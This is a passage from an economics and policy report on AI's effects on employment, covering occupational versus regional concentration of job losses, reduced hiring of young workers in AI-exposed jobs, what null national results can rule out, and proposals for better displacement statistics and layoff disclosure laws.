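Losses can be spread evenly across places and still fall heavily on a few kinds of worker. Autor's remark that clerical work had no capital explains why the public hardly noticed the loss of clerical jobs, but not how the clerks did afterward. The half of workers hit hardest by a geographically even shock might live in every city in the country, each among thousands of neighbors whose jobs are safe.

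A secretary who loses her job in a prosperous city has some advantages. She can sell her house for a good price, her husband probably still has work, and local restaurants and hospitals are still hiring. But if employers everywhere need fewer secretaries, moving to another city won't help her stay in her occupation. A furniture worker in Hickory whose skills were still wanted elsewhere could have moved, although few did.

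Competition for jobs may also be stronger within an occupation than citywide figures suggest. Blank and Maghzian estimate that each extra percentage point of job destruction in a single industry within a city makes a displaced worker's loss 4% larger. If AI eliminated 1% of a city's jobs in a year but 6% of its administrative jobs, the 6% might be the better guide to a displaced secretary's loss.

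The same estimate gives a rough idea of how much geography alone would add to the harm. At Goldman's average pace, AI displaces 0.9% of workers a year. In EIG's ten most exposed zones the rate would be about 1.1%, which raises each displaced worker's loss by less than 1%. In San Jose, using the Tufts ratio, it would be 1.4%, which raises the loss by about 2%. If AI were as concentrated as the China shock, the rate in the worst zones would be 5.2%, and the loss would be about 17% larger. (In the hundred-town example, these rates mean 108, 144 and 522 lost jobs in a town with room to re-employ 200 people.)

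The evidence that AI job losses will concentrate in particular regions is fairly weak. Some cities will probably lose more jobs than others, but the differences look too small to cause much extra harm by themselves. The evidence is much better that losses will concentrate in particular occupations, and this pattern appears even in the Tufts index, which was meant to show differences between places.

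The exposure maps all apply national rates to every place, so they assume that an occupation carries the same risk everywhere. But employers decide about layoffs one workplace at a time, as AT&T did when it switched neighboring cities to dial service years apart. A town that depends on one claims office might have ordinary exposure on every map until the insurer closes the office.

The conclusion would change if job losses in the hardest-hit zones ran at several times the national rate, instead of 1.2 to 1.6 times. It would be even stronger evidence if house prices fell and local shops laid off workers more than in similar zones, because the damage would be spreading beyond the people AI displaced. San Jose, Washington and Durham are sensible places to look first, along with small towns that depend on a single office employer. A few calm years wouldn't rule out concentrated losses, since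 manufacturing losses in the zones exposed to Chinese imports kept growing for years after the imports leveled off.

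## Missing hires and the limits of national employment data

If a fifth of an insurer's claims clerks quit each year and the insurer stops replacing them, only 51 of every 100 will be left after three years. Nobody has lost a job to automation, so the displacement rate is zero. The people harmed are those who would have filled the other 49 jobs, and most of them will never know it.

Government statistics only partly capture these people. Those who are looking for work count as unemployed, but a graduate who settles for a bar job counts as employed, and one who goes back to university usually counts as out of the labor force. Goldman's 9% figure excludes all of them, and the bank expects slower hiring to reduce employment by a further 3%.

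The shortfall in white-collar jobs may already be large. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to found after serving as Commerce Secretary, and the Burning Glass Institute. They put white-collar employment at 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But the 1.5 million gap depends on extending the 2005–19 trend for seven years, through a pandemic, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it. To tell whether AI contributed, economists need to know whom employers stopped hiring, and for which jobs.

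### Payroll records of young workers

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow one set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any time. The researchers matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by the share of their tasks that a large language model could speed up.

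They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%.

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. So for every 100 young people who had exposed jobs in November 2022, there are now 89. If exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would be 110. The shortfall is

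1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

or 19%. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The 19% compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in less exposed ones, so it is not the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. A young person who switches from an exposed job to a less exposed one counts twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. Suppose that, of 100 young workers, 57 have exposed jobs and 43 have other jobs, roughly the split in November 2022. If four of the 57 go into nursing instead of accounting, exposed employment falls 7% and other employment rises 9%. The shortfall is 15%, although all 100 still have jobs.

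Some of the real gap probably arose this way, since total employment of 22–25-year-olds at these firms fell only 1.9%. Switching can't explain all of it, though, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%. If employment of 22–25-year-olds had grown as fast as the firms' total, it would be 7–8% higher.

After 2022, employers hired fewer young people into jobs highly exposed to AI. Almost none of this decline would appear in a displacement rate. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs over the same period, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others.

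Some evidence suggests that AI is the reason. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them. In occupations where this kind of use was one standard deviation higher, young employment grew about 10 points less, and the link weakened steadily with age. Using Claude for help had no such link to young employment, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. In the most exposed occupations, young employment also fell most steeply in the states that use Claude most.

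A possible explanation is that AI can replace knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate offers, but not judgment that takes years of practice. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors call this evidence suggestive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

### Was it AI?

The gap has kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates the main results monthly. But several other changes affected office work at about the same time, some of them earlier.

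*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026, revised October) measures unemployment risk using monthly records of unemployment insurance claims. Workers in exposed occupations such as computing normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than workers in construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, the risk in exposed occupations leveled off, even though AI use was spreading.

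Claims records leave out most new graduates, who haven't worked long enough to claim, so Frank and his coauthors also studied over 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and later went into exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that gap also opened before ChatGPT's release.

Interest rates are the leading possible explanation for the unemployment gap between AI-exposed and other occupations. The Federal Reserve began raising its rate in March 2022, and the gap closely followed that rate. Once Frank and colleagues accounted for interest rates, the period since ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more.

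Brynjolfsson and his coauthors make a good case from timing that the fall in young employment in exposed occupations is more than a pandemic boom wearing off. By mid-2020, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018–19. By November 2022, that gain was gone. If only the boom were fading, the fall should have stopped there, but relative employment dropped about another 17 points, and the gap was still widening in 2026, after interest rates had come down.

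Their reply on interest rates is weaker. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves their estimate unchanged, at an 18-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths. But that sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may be a poor guide to how software firms or consultancies responded to expensive borrowing. Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that Lee Tucker, who found a 12.4% relative decline for 22–24-year-olds in government records, attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

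They also report that similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI. Young people in office work seem to suffer whenever firms stop hiring. But it is odd for the pattern to last more than three years without a recession.

Education is the most serious challenge to the 18-point estimate. Exposed occupations employ many more college graduates, so anything that has hurt recent graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and his coauthors adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate falls to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They argue that adjusting for education may remove part of the real effect, because formal education teaches the kind of knowledge that AI can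 replace. They also find the same split between exposed and other jobs in occupations that employ few graduates. Their argument is fair, but no one can yet tell which estimate is closer to the truth, so a range of 9 to 18 points is a better summary than either number alone.

ADP's clients may not be typical employers either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The gap was similar in both sources for professional, information and financial firms, at over 20 points. The sources differ on education, health care and government, where young people in exposed jobs did much better than others in the household survey. Some graduates may therefore have found office work at hospitals, schools and public agencies that ADP doesn't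 cover. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which accounts for part of the difference.

SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, by Neale Mahoney and two colleagues at Stanford's economic policy institute, sensibly treats AI as an unlikely cause of the first drop in hiring but a plausible cause of its recent widening. AI could do very little in 2022, when hiring first fell. In an earlier version of the payroll study that adjusts for shocks to each firm, the decline among young workers is not notable until 2024, when AI could do much more and more people used it.

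### Danish workers and American graduates

Danish data allow a more direct test, because Humlum and Vestergaard could link surveys of workers' AI use to administrative records of their jobs and pay. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed people's tasks and how they spent their time but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. By the second round of the study, nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, and Humlum and Vestergaard still found no measurable effect on earnings.

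This is good evidence that AI hasn't harmed the average person who uses it at work. It is much weaker evidence about missing hires, because people a firm never hired aren't among its AI users. Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career employment, but it was not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect it to happen there first. A firm might still hold off hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, whether or not it encourages its current staff to use it.

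American graduates have the most to lose from a hiring freeze, and the results for them conflict. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, partly because more of them started in lower-paying sectors.

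Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied June, July and August 2026 because they thought this was the first summer when enough employers used AI for an effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

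These findings can coexist. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of at a software firm does not raise unemployment but lowers the average earnings of their graduating class. Fairlie and Wu also used the government's monthly household survey, which includes few recent graduates, so a moderate rise in unemployment among them could go undetected.

The tasks in a job can change while its title stays the same. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to list the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, employers advertised less work that AI can do. About half of the decline came from advertising different jobs and about 40% from rewriting similar jobs to include fewer such tasks. Both changes mattered for junior jobs. Counts of people in each occupation don't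 capture the rewriting, so they can't show whether junior analysts still get the routine work that earlier analysts learned from.

### Why a bad start matters

Graduates may not be able to wait out a hiring slowdown, since research suggests that many people who leave university in a recession earn less for years. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian graduates who entered the labor market in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, adding up to a little under half a year's pay. Long-tenured American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs when unemployment was low lost about three times as much, but far more people can have a bad start than can lose a job they have held for years.

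The Canadian graduates recovered largely by moving to better employers once firms were hiring again. If AI permanently reduces demand for junior staff, fewer graduates may be able to recover this way. Mei and Rindels found that young workers who lose jobs to technology recover better than older ones, but the young workers they studied had already been hired once and had some experience to offer.

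Students can respond to a lasting change in a way that they can't respond to a recession. After dial telephones replaced operators, young women took office jobs instead. Students who see firms hiring fewer junior programmers can choose another subject, which is harder for those who have already graduated. But it isn't clear that students should avoid subjects that AI can handle. Frank and his coauthors found that graduates whose courses covered more of the work AI can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release, and higher starting pay if they went into jobs highly exposed to AI.

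### The national picture

Most national studies have found nothing unusual. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share in occupations exposed to it should fall. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the lab's researchers report that this share barely moved in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The overall mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did after office computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. Unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed occupations.

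The researchers write that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would clearly detect a house burning down. The payroll study can be used to estimate how large a missed effect could be. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of ADP's sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point shortfall among those workers comes to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2% of all jobs. A shortfall of that size, spread over hundreds of occupations and several years, would be hard to tell from ordinary change.

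Unemployment data lead to the same conclusion as the occupational mix. SIEPR calculates that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, using a measure of exposure that counts the tasks people already use Claude for.

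McCrory repeated the point in July 2026, writing that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" and that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). His reason was that AI's abilities are uneven. No occupation has all of its tasks handled by Claude, he argued, and complicated work still needs people to direct it and catch mistakes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Both could still turn out to be right, because McCrory was describing the present and the next year.

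Economists compare unemployment in exposed and other occupations by assigning each unemployed person to the occupation of their last job. This omits people who have just left university and never had a job, who are the most likely to be affected by missing hires.

Errors in measuring exposure also make it harder to find an effect. A separate review for Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it. If researchers put some affected occupations in the unaffected group, the two groups will look more alike than they should.

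### What the null results can rule out

A study may find no effect because there is none or because the data are too noisy to detect one. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the smallest gap in unemployment they could reliably detect is about 1 percentage point, or about 430,000 people in the most exposed quarter of the labor force. If a displaced worker spends seven months unemployed, as estimated earlier, AI would have to displace about 730,000 people a year from those occupations to open such a gap. Goldman's average pace of 1.5 million a year would open a gap of about two points if all the displacement were in those occupations. The unemployment data are therefore decent evidence that AI isn't yet displacing exposed workers at Goldman's pace, but displacement at a third of that pace would be too small to detect reliably.

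Meng and Chen, both at New York University, ask a similar question about employment. They use the surveys in which Americans report how much of their working time they spend with AI and how much time it saves them. Over the period of their main comparison, people saved about 36 minutes for every 100 minutes of AI use. Meng and Chen then imagine the worst case for workers, in which employers turn all of the saved time into job cuts. An occupation that uses AI for 10% of its hours would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. They write this as

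fall in employment ≈ q × share of hours spent using AI

where q is 0.36 in the worst case and 0 if AI costs no jobs. (The exact version uses logarithms, which makes little difference for changes this small.) With Americans saving about 2.2% of their work hours in 2026, the worst case amounts to about 3.6 million jobs nationwide.

They then re-estimate the Budget Lab's comparison using the government's monthly household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew 1.3% more in exposed occupations than in others. Because the survey is small, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is wide, running from 5.0% slower growth to 7.6% faster. If AI use rises in proportion to exposure, the exposed group spent about 13 more of every 100 hours with AI than the other group did. In the worst case, employment in the exposed group would then fall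 a little under 5% relative to the other group, which is just inside the interval.

Meng and Chen express the same result as the largest q consistent with the data. If that value were below the worst case, the data would rule out the worst case.

| Comparison | Largest q the data allow | q if all saved time became job cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget Lab method | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Budget Lab method, with the 2015–19 trend removed | 0.38 | 0.36 |
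| Bharat Chandar's method | 0.45 | 0.35 |

On these assumptions, the employment data that commentators cite as proof that AI hasn't eliminated jobs are consistent with AI having eliminated every job it could.

These results are also compatible with AI having created jobs, and failing to rule out harm is not evidence of harm. The best single estimate is that exposed occupations grew faster. If the worst case were true, a survey of this size would produce an estimate that favorable only about one time in thirty. The test also only narrowly failed to rule out the worst case. An earlier version of the second comparison in the table did rule it out, and the conclusion changed only when Meng and Chen ran many more simulations to calculate the interval. They use the worst case as a boundary for their test and don't suggest that it happened.

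The calculation makes the strong assumption that AI affects employment equally, per hour of use, in every occupation. It also assumes that nothing else has pushed exposed and other occupations apart since 2022, although interest rates may well have. Finally, it assumes that nobody has moved from one group to the other, since a displaced programmer who becomes a teacher would make the gap look larger. The estimates of time savings come from a survey of workers, who may misjudge how much time a chatbot saves them. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they made their main choices after seeing the results, which makes a narrow margin less trustworthy in either direction.

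The most important assumption is probably the one about who uses AI. If people in supposedly unexposed jobs use it nearly as much as people in exposed jobs, the two groups will lose similar shares of jobs, and comparing them will miss most of the damage. The little evidence available suggests they do. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI hours rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as the calculation assumes. Meng and Chen caution that such broad averages don't reveal the pattern among individual occupations. But if the slope were that shallow, the worst case would produce a gap of only about 1% between the two groups, which is too small for this survey to detect.

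None of this establishes whether the 19% shortfall among young workers is real or whether AI caused it. Meng and Chen did not convert that figure to their scale because they couldn't match the payroll study's occupations to their own data.

National data should become more informative as people use AI more. If AI hours doubled and employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, the gap between the two groups would be about 9%. The same small survey would then have a good chance of detecting it, so finding no gap in 2028 would be much stronger evidence than finding none today.

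## What AI job forecasts should report

Even an accurate forecast that AI will displace 9% of workers over ten years doesn't show how bad the worst year will be or how much a displaced worker will lose. Forecasters could calculate some of this from figures they already have. They should publish seven more measures alongside the average and leave blank any whose value is unknown.

### Seven measures to put beside the average

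The most useful addition is the yearly path, meaning the share of workers displaced in each year, with the highest year marked. Suppose AI displaces a share D of workers over ten years, and adoption follows an S-shaped curve that has reached a share aₜ of its eventual level by year t. Then

share displaced in year t = D × (aₜ − aₜ₋₁) / (a₁₀ − a₀)

Forecasters should publish the projected path of displacement for a slow adoption curve and a fast one, such as Levy Yeyati's. They can check the adoption curve against the Census Bureau's survey of firms within weeks, but they will wait years for a good count of the people displaced. A smooth path can mislead readers by making the peak in displacement look predictable. The peak's height and date depend on the speed of adoption, which forecasters can't estimate precisely from the first few years of data.

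A forecast should also keep displaced workers, hires that employers never make, and the net change in jobs apart:

net change in jobs = jobs created − jobs lost to displacement − jobs left unfilled

If AI displaces 15 million people, leaves 5 million jobs unfilled and creates 20 million jobs, the net change is zero, even though millions of people have to start again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the jobs gained and lost at each workplace about seven months late. No official source counts hires that were never made. The best evidence compares young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI with their employment in other jobs, but this method can count one person twice, and its results change a lot with the adjustments researchers make.

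Forecasts should report the loss per displaced worker as the present value of lost pay, in years of previous pay. Multiplying this by the number of people displaced gives the total loss. Social Security and state wage records supply the data, but measuring a five-year loss takes at least five years, and forecasters have to extrapolate most twenty-year losses. The choice of comparison group can change the estimate by a quarter or more, so forecasters should name the group they use and give a low and a high figure.

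To show how unequal the losses are, forecasters can report the share that falls on the worst-hit 1% of all workers. The same wage records could provide this figure, with the same delay, if researchers published the spread of losses as well as the average. If AI displaces 9% of workers and each loses the same amount, the worst-hit 1% bear about 11% of the total. That is the minimum at this displacement rate, because any inequality among the displaced raises the share. The measure works better in years of pay than in dollars, because in dollars a lawyer who loses $150,000 counts three times as much as a clerk who loses $50,000, although the clerk may be in worse trouble.

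Forecasters should count the commuting zones and occupations where AI displaces more than a fixed share of workers in one year. For commuting zones, 2% is a sensible threshold. Ordinary displacement already affects about 1.5% of the US labor force each year, so a typical zone above the threshold would have more than twice its usual number of displaced workers. Occupations need a higher threshold, such as 5%, because losses vary much more between occupations than between zones. County payroll records arrive in about half a year but give only net changes, and detailed official figures on occupations come out once a year. The count depends heavily on the threshold. At Goldman's average pace, probably no zone would pass 2%, but the ten most exposed zones would average 1.1%, so a 1% threshold would include several of them.

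Forecasts should also report each measure under a recession scenario, stating the assumed depth of the recession and the share of job losses that fall in it. The evidence for such scenarios comes from only a few past downturns, and readers may mistake the scenario for a prediction.

The last measure is the share of displaced workers who are out of the labor force three and ten years later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of displaced workers reaches back only three years, so a ten-year figure requires following individuals, as Autor and his coauthors did with factory workers. The measure will include some people who retired by choice. Figures for small groups can also vary widely between surveys. Among long-tenured displaced men aged 55–64, the Bureau reports that the share who had left the labor force fell 17 percentage points between the last two surveys, to 19.6%. Their prospects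 are unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

### The measures applied to 9% over ten years

The table shows the recommended figures for Goldman's forecast. A dagger (†) marks figures that depend on an assumption nobody has tested for AI, and an empty cell means nobody has a good estimate.

| | Even pace | Slow curve | Fast curve | Half in a two-year recession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
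| Highest yearly displacement rate | 0.9% | 1.1%† | 2.5%† | 2.25%† |
| People displaced per year at that rate | 1.5 million | 1.9 million† | 4.3 million† | 3.8 million† |
| People displaced over ten years | 15 million | 15 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| Hires not made | 5 million | | | |
| Net change in jobs | | | | |
| Average loss per displaced worker, in years of pay | 0.8–1.4† | 0.8–1.4† | 1.2–1.6† | 1.5–2.1† |
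| Total loss, in years of pay | 12–21 million† | 12–21 million† | 18–23 million† | 22–32 million† |
| Share of the loss borne by the worst-hit 1% of all workers | at least 11% | at least 11% | at least 11% | at least 15%† |
| Share of the loss borne by the worst-hit tenth of displaced workers | | | | |
| Commuting zones losing over 2% of workers in the peak year | none† | none† | probably most† | probably most† |
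| Occupations losing over 5% of workers in the peak year | at least 2† | at least 2† | at least 2† | at least 2† |
| Displaced workers out of the labor force within three years | 13%† | 13%† | | 16%† |
| Displaced workers out of the labor force after ten years | | | | |

If Goldman's 9% were the eventual total on Levy Yeyati's slow path, job losses would peak at 0.75% a year, but about a third of them would come after the tenth year. Fitting them all into ten years would raise the peak to 1.1%. So anyone who forecasts 9% within a decade is assuming either a larger eventual total or a faster pace.

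The losses per worker come from Davis and von Wachter's estimates at different unemployment rates. The low ends are a quarter smaller, to allow for their strict comparison group. Losses are somewhat higher on the fast curve because AI would push unemployment from about 4% to about 5.5% at the peak. The recession column assumes unemployment of 8% or more. People displaced in such a recession lose more than other displaced workers, so the worst-hit 1% bear at least 15% of the total loss.

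The zone counts assume that losses follow the Tufts index, in which San Jose, the most exposed metro area, has 1.6 times the national rate. At a national peak of 1.1%, even San Jose stays under 2%. On the fast curve and in the recession, the national rate is above 2%. In the same index, programmers and writers have about nine times the national rate, so both occupations would lose around 8% a year even at a steady pace. Other occupations probably pass 5% too.

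The 13% in the last part of the table is the share of all workers displaced in 2023–25 who had left the labor force by January 2026. Mei and Rindels found that a recession adds about 5 points for workers displaced by technology, and the 16% includes that increase for the half who lose their jobs in the recession. The table omits Levy Yeyati's 26% for the fast path because it comes from a shock three and a half times as large as Goldman's.

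At the same average of 0.9% a year, the peak rate and the total loss each vary almost threefold, mostly because of timing. Geography matters little until the national rate nears 2%, whereas occupations cross their threshold at any pace. The net change in jobs is left blank because forecasters disagree even about its direction. Briggs expects no long-run loss, and Acemoglu expects a modest one.

### What the US already counts

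No official American statistic counts people displaced by AI. The survey of displaced workers, which has run every other January since 1984, comes closest to the right definition. The latest one covered 2023–25 and came out on August 27, 2026, so a person who lost a job in January 2023 appeared in the published figures more than three and a half years later. Someone laid off in January 2026 will not be counted until the 2028 survey.

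In the survey, 44.4% of long-tenured displaced workers lost their jobs because their employer abolished their position or shift. Jobs lost to automation would usually fall into this category, but employers also abolish positions for many other reasons.

Monthly data arrive much faster but don't show causes. In November 2026, for example, US employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The figure doesn't show whether AI, interest rates or something else explains the miss. The monthly layoff count doesn't show causes either.

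Records that link workers to their employers are the best source for measuring lost pay and following people who leave, but they come late. The study of factory workers that Autor and his coauthors published in 2025 used data that ended in 2019. The wage reports that employers file with the states also generally leave out occupation, so researchers can see that a woman's pay fell by a third but not that she used to be a payroll clerk. Private payroll data such as ADP's are available sooner and include job titles, but they cover only one company's clients.

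The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws also require employers to warn workers and officials before a mass layoff. The federal law applies to employers with at least 100 employees that lay off at least 50 people at one location, and New York's applies to employers with at least 50 employees that lay off at least 25, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. An insurer that cuts 20 clerks at each of ten offices may therefore lay off 200 people without filing a notice. Only about 45% of the long-tenured workers displaced in 2023–25 received written notice, including 42% of those whose employers had abolished their positions.

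### Cuts that employers blame on AI

The most quoted number on AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a private firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and tallies the cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. It attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025, about 5% of the total. The figure for January to November 2026 was 142,393, or 21%, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's data.

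The rise in AI's share of announced job cuts from 5% to 21% exaggerates the growth in cuts blamed on AI, because total cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that employers announced a total of 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. Much of the fall came from government cuts, which dropped by 92%. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up about 12%. Cuts blamed on AI still rose to about two and a half times the previous year's number.

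The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May, according to CME Group (2026), about 1,200 in October and 20,992 in November. The count also combines cuts planned for next month with cuts planned for years ahead. Consumer products companies announced the most cuts of any industry in November, when Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the most on record.

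The number of job cuts attributed to AI also depends on which categories are counted. Through September 2025, the firm had linked 17,375 cuts explicitly to AI and another 20,219 to "technological updates", which might involve AI, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). Counting both would have more than doubled the total.

Even so, at the 2026 pace, employers would blame AI for only about 155,000 announced cuts a year, a tenth of Goldman's average of 1.5 million. But announcements cover a small share of job losses. All the cuts that the firm tracking announcements counted in 2026, for any reason, come to about 4% of the layoffs and discharges in the government's monthly data.

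Employers have reasons to blame AI too often. A review for Brookings points out that people who are regularly asked how they plan to save money with AI have an incentive to credit it with too many of their decisions. A chief executive can blame AI for a layoff with some pride, but would be embarrassed to admit having hired too many people after the pandemic. The firm itself and the labor data company Lightcast say that a plan citing AI should name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). This is a sensible test, because a company that can't name the tasks is probably cutting jobs for some other reason.

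Employers also have reasons to blame AI too rarely, and New York is the clearest example. Since March 2025, the state's form for mass-layoff notices has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the following year or so, and none blamed AI or automation. AI may have caused no mass layoffs there, but the question is only a checkbox on a form, and the state never added it to the law. Employers may not know whether they have to answer, or whether AI counts if it was only one reason for the layoffs.

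Employers can truthfully attribute some AI-related job cuts to other causes. For example, an insurer that merges two departments because software now reads the claims can call it restructuring. In November 2025, employers attributed 20,217 job cuts to restructuring and 6,280 to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Report* (2025). Neither count includes workers who quit and were never replaced.

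The actual number of AI layoffs could be higher or lower than employers report, and a change in the reported number may mean only that blaming AI has become more fashionable. Forecasters can still use the reports to decide which industries to examine with better data, for example when reports of AI layoffs spread from technology companies to insurers and soap makers, as they did in November.

### Proposals to collect more

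Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in late 2025. It would require listed companies, federal agencies and some other firms to report each quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they left unfilled, substantially because of AI. The Department of Labor would publish the results, which would be the first official American count of hires not made. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* listed the bill in mid-2026 as assigned to the Senate's labor committee, with no funding. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

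The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, relies more on statistical agencies. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys and authorize $53.5 million over five years, including $24 million for better forecasts, some of them for the occupations most sensitive to AI. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and estimate its share of the job losses, according to The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection*. Warner also sponsors a narrower bill, which several leading AI companies support. It would let companies volunteer data on how people use AI at work but wouldn't require them to link any job losses to AI.

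Two suggestions from a Senate hearing in July 2026 look more promising than asking employers why they cut jobs, because neither depends on an employer's opinion. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked Congress to add occupations to wage records and to link business surveys on AI use to the same firms' hiring and pay. Humlum and Vestergaard could already do something similar with Danish records. With occupations in the wage records, economists could measure lost pay for payroll clerks or programmers.

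States have moved faster than Congress, mostly by changing layoff notices:

- Connecticut has required employers since October 1, 2026 to state in mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs relate to AI or another technological change, according to the National Law Review. Unlike New York's checkbox, this is a legal duty.
- New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would make businesses with more than 100 employees, and all listed ones, report AI's effects on hiring every year. It was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in August, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.
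- California enacted a law on notice of technological displacement on September 30, 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) records. The governor had already ordered a public dashboard of AI's effects on employment by sector, built from unemployment insurance data, according to the law firm Littler.

Counts of AI layoffs may not be comparable when laws define AI's role differently. Suppose an insurer lays off 60 clerks, partly because of new software and partly because it lost a large contract. Connecticut's rule would require the insurer to report AI as a contributing factor. Under the PREPARE Act, the insurer would have to decide whether AI was a substantial factor. An earlier version of California's law, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, counted only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or other automation, so it would have excluded these clerks. That version also defined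 a "technological cessation in hiring", an unusual attempt to name hires not made.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. This is often impossible for a single layoff, because a manager who combined a new system with a budget cut may not know which mattered more. Researchers can avoid attributing individual layoffs by comparing many firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, which is another reason to prefer linked data.

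### Objections to reporting more than the average

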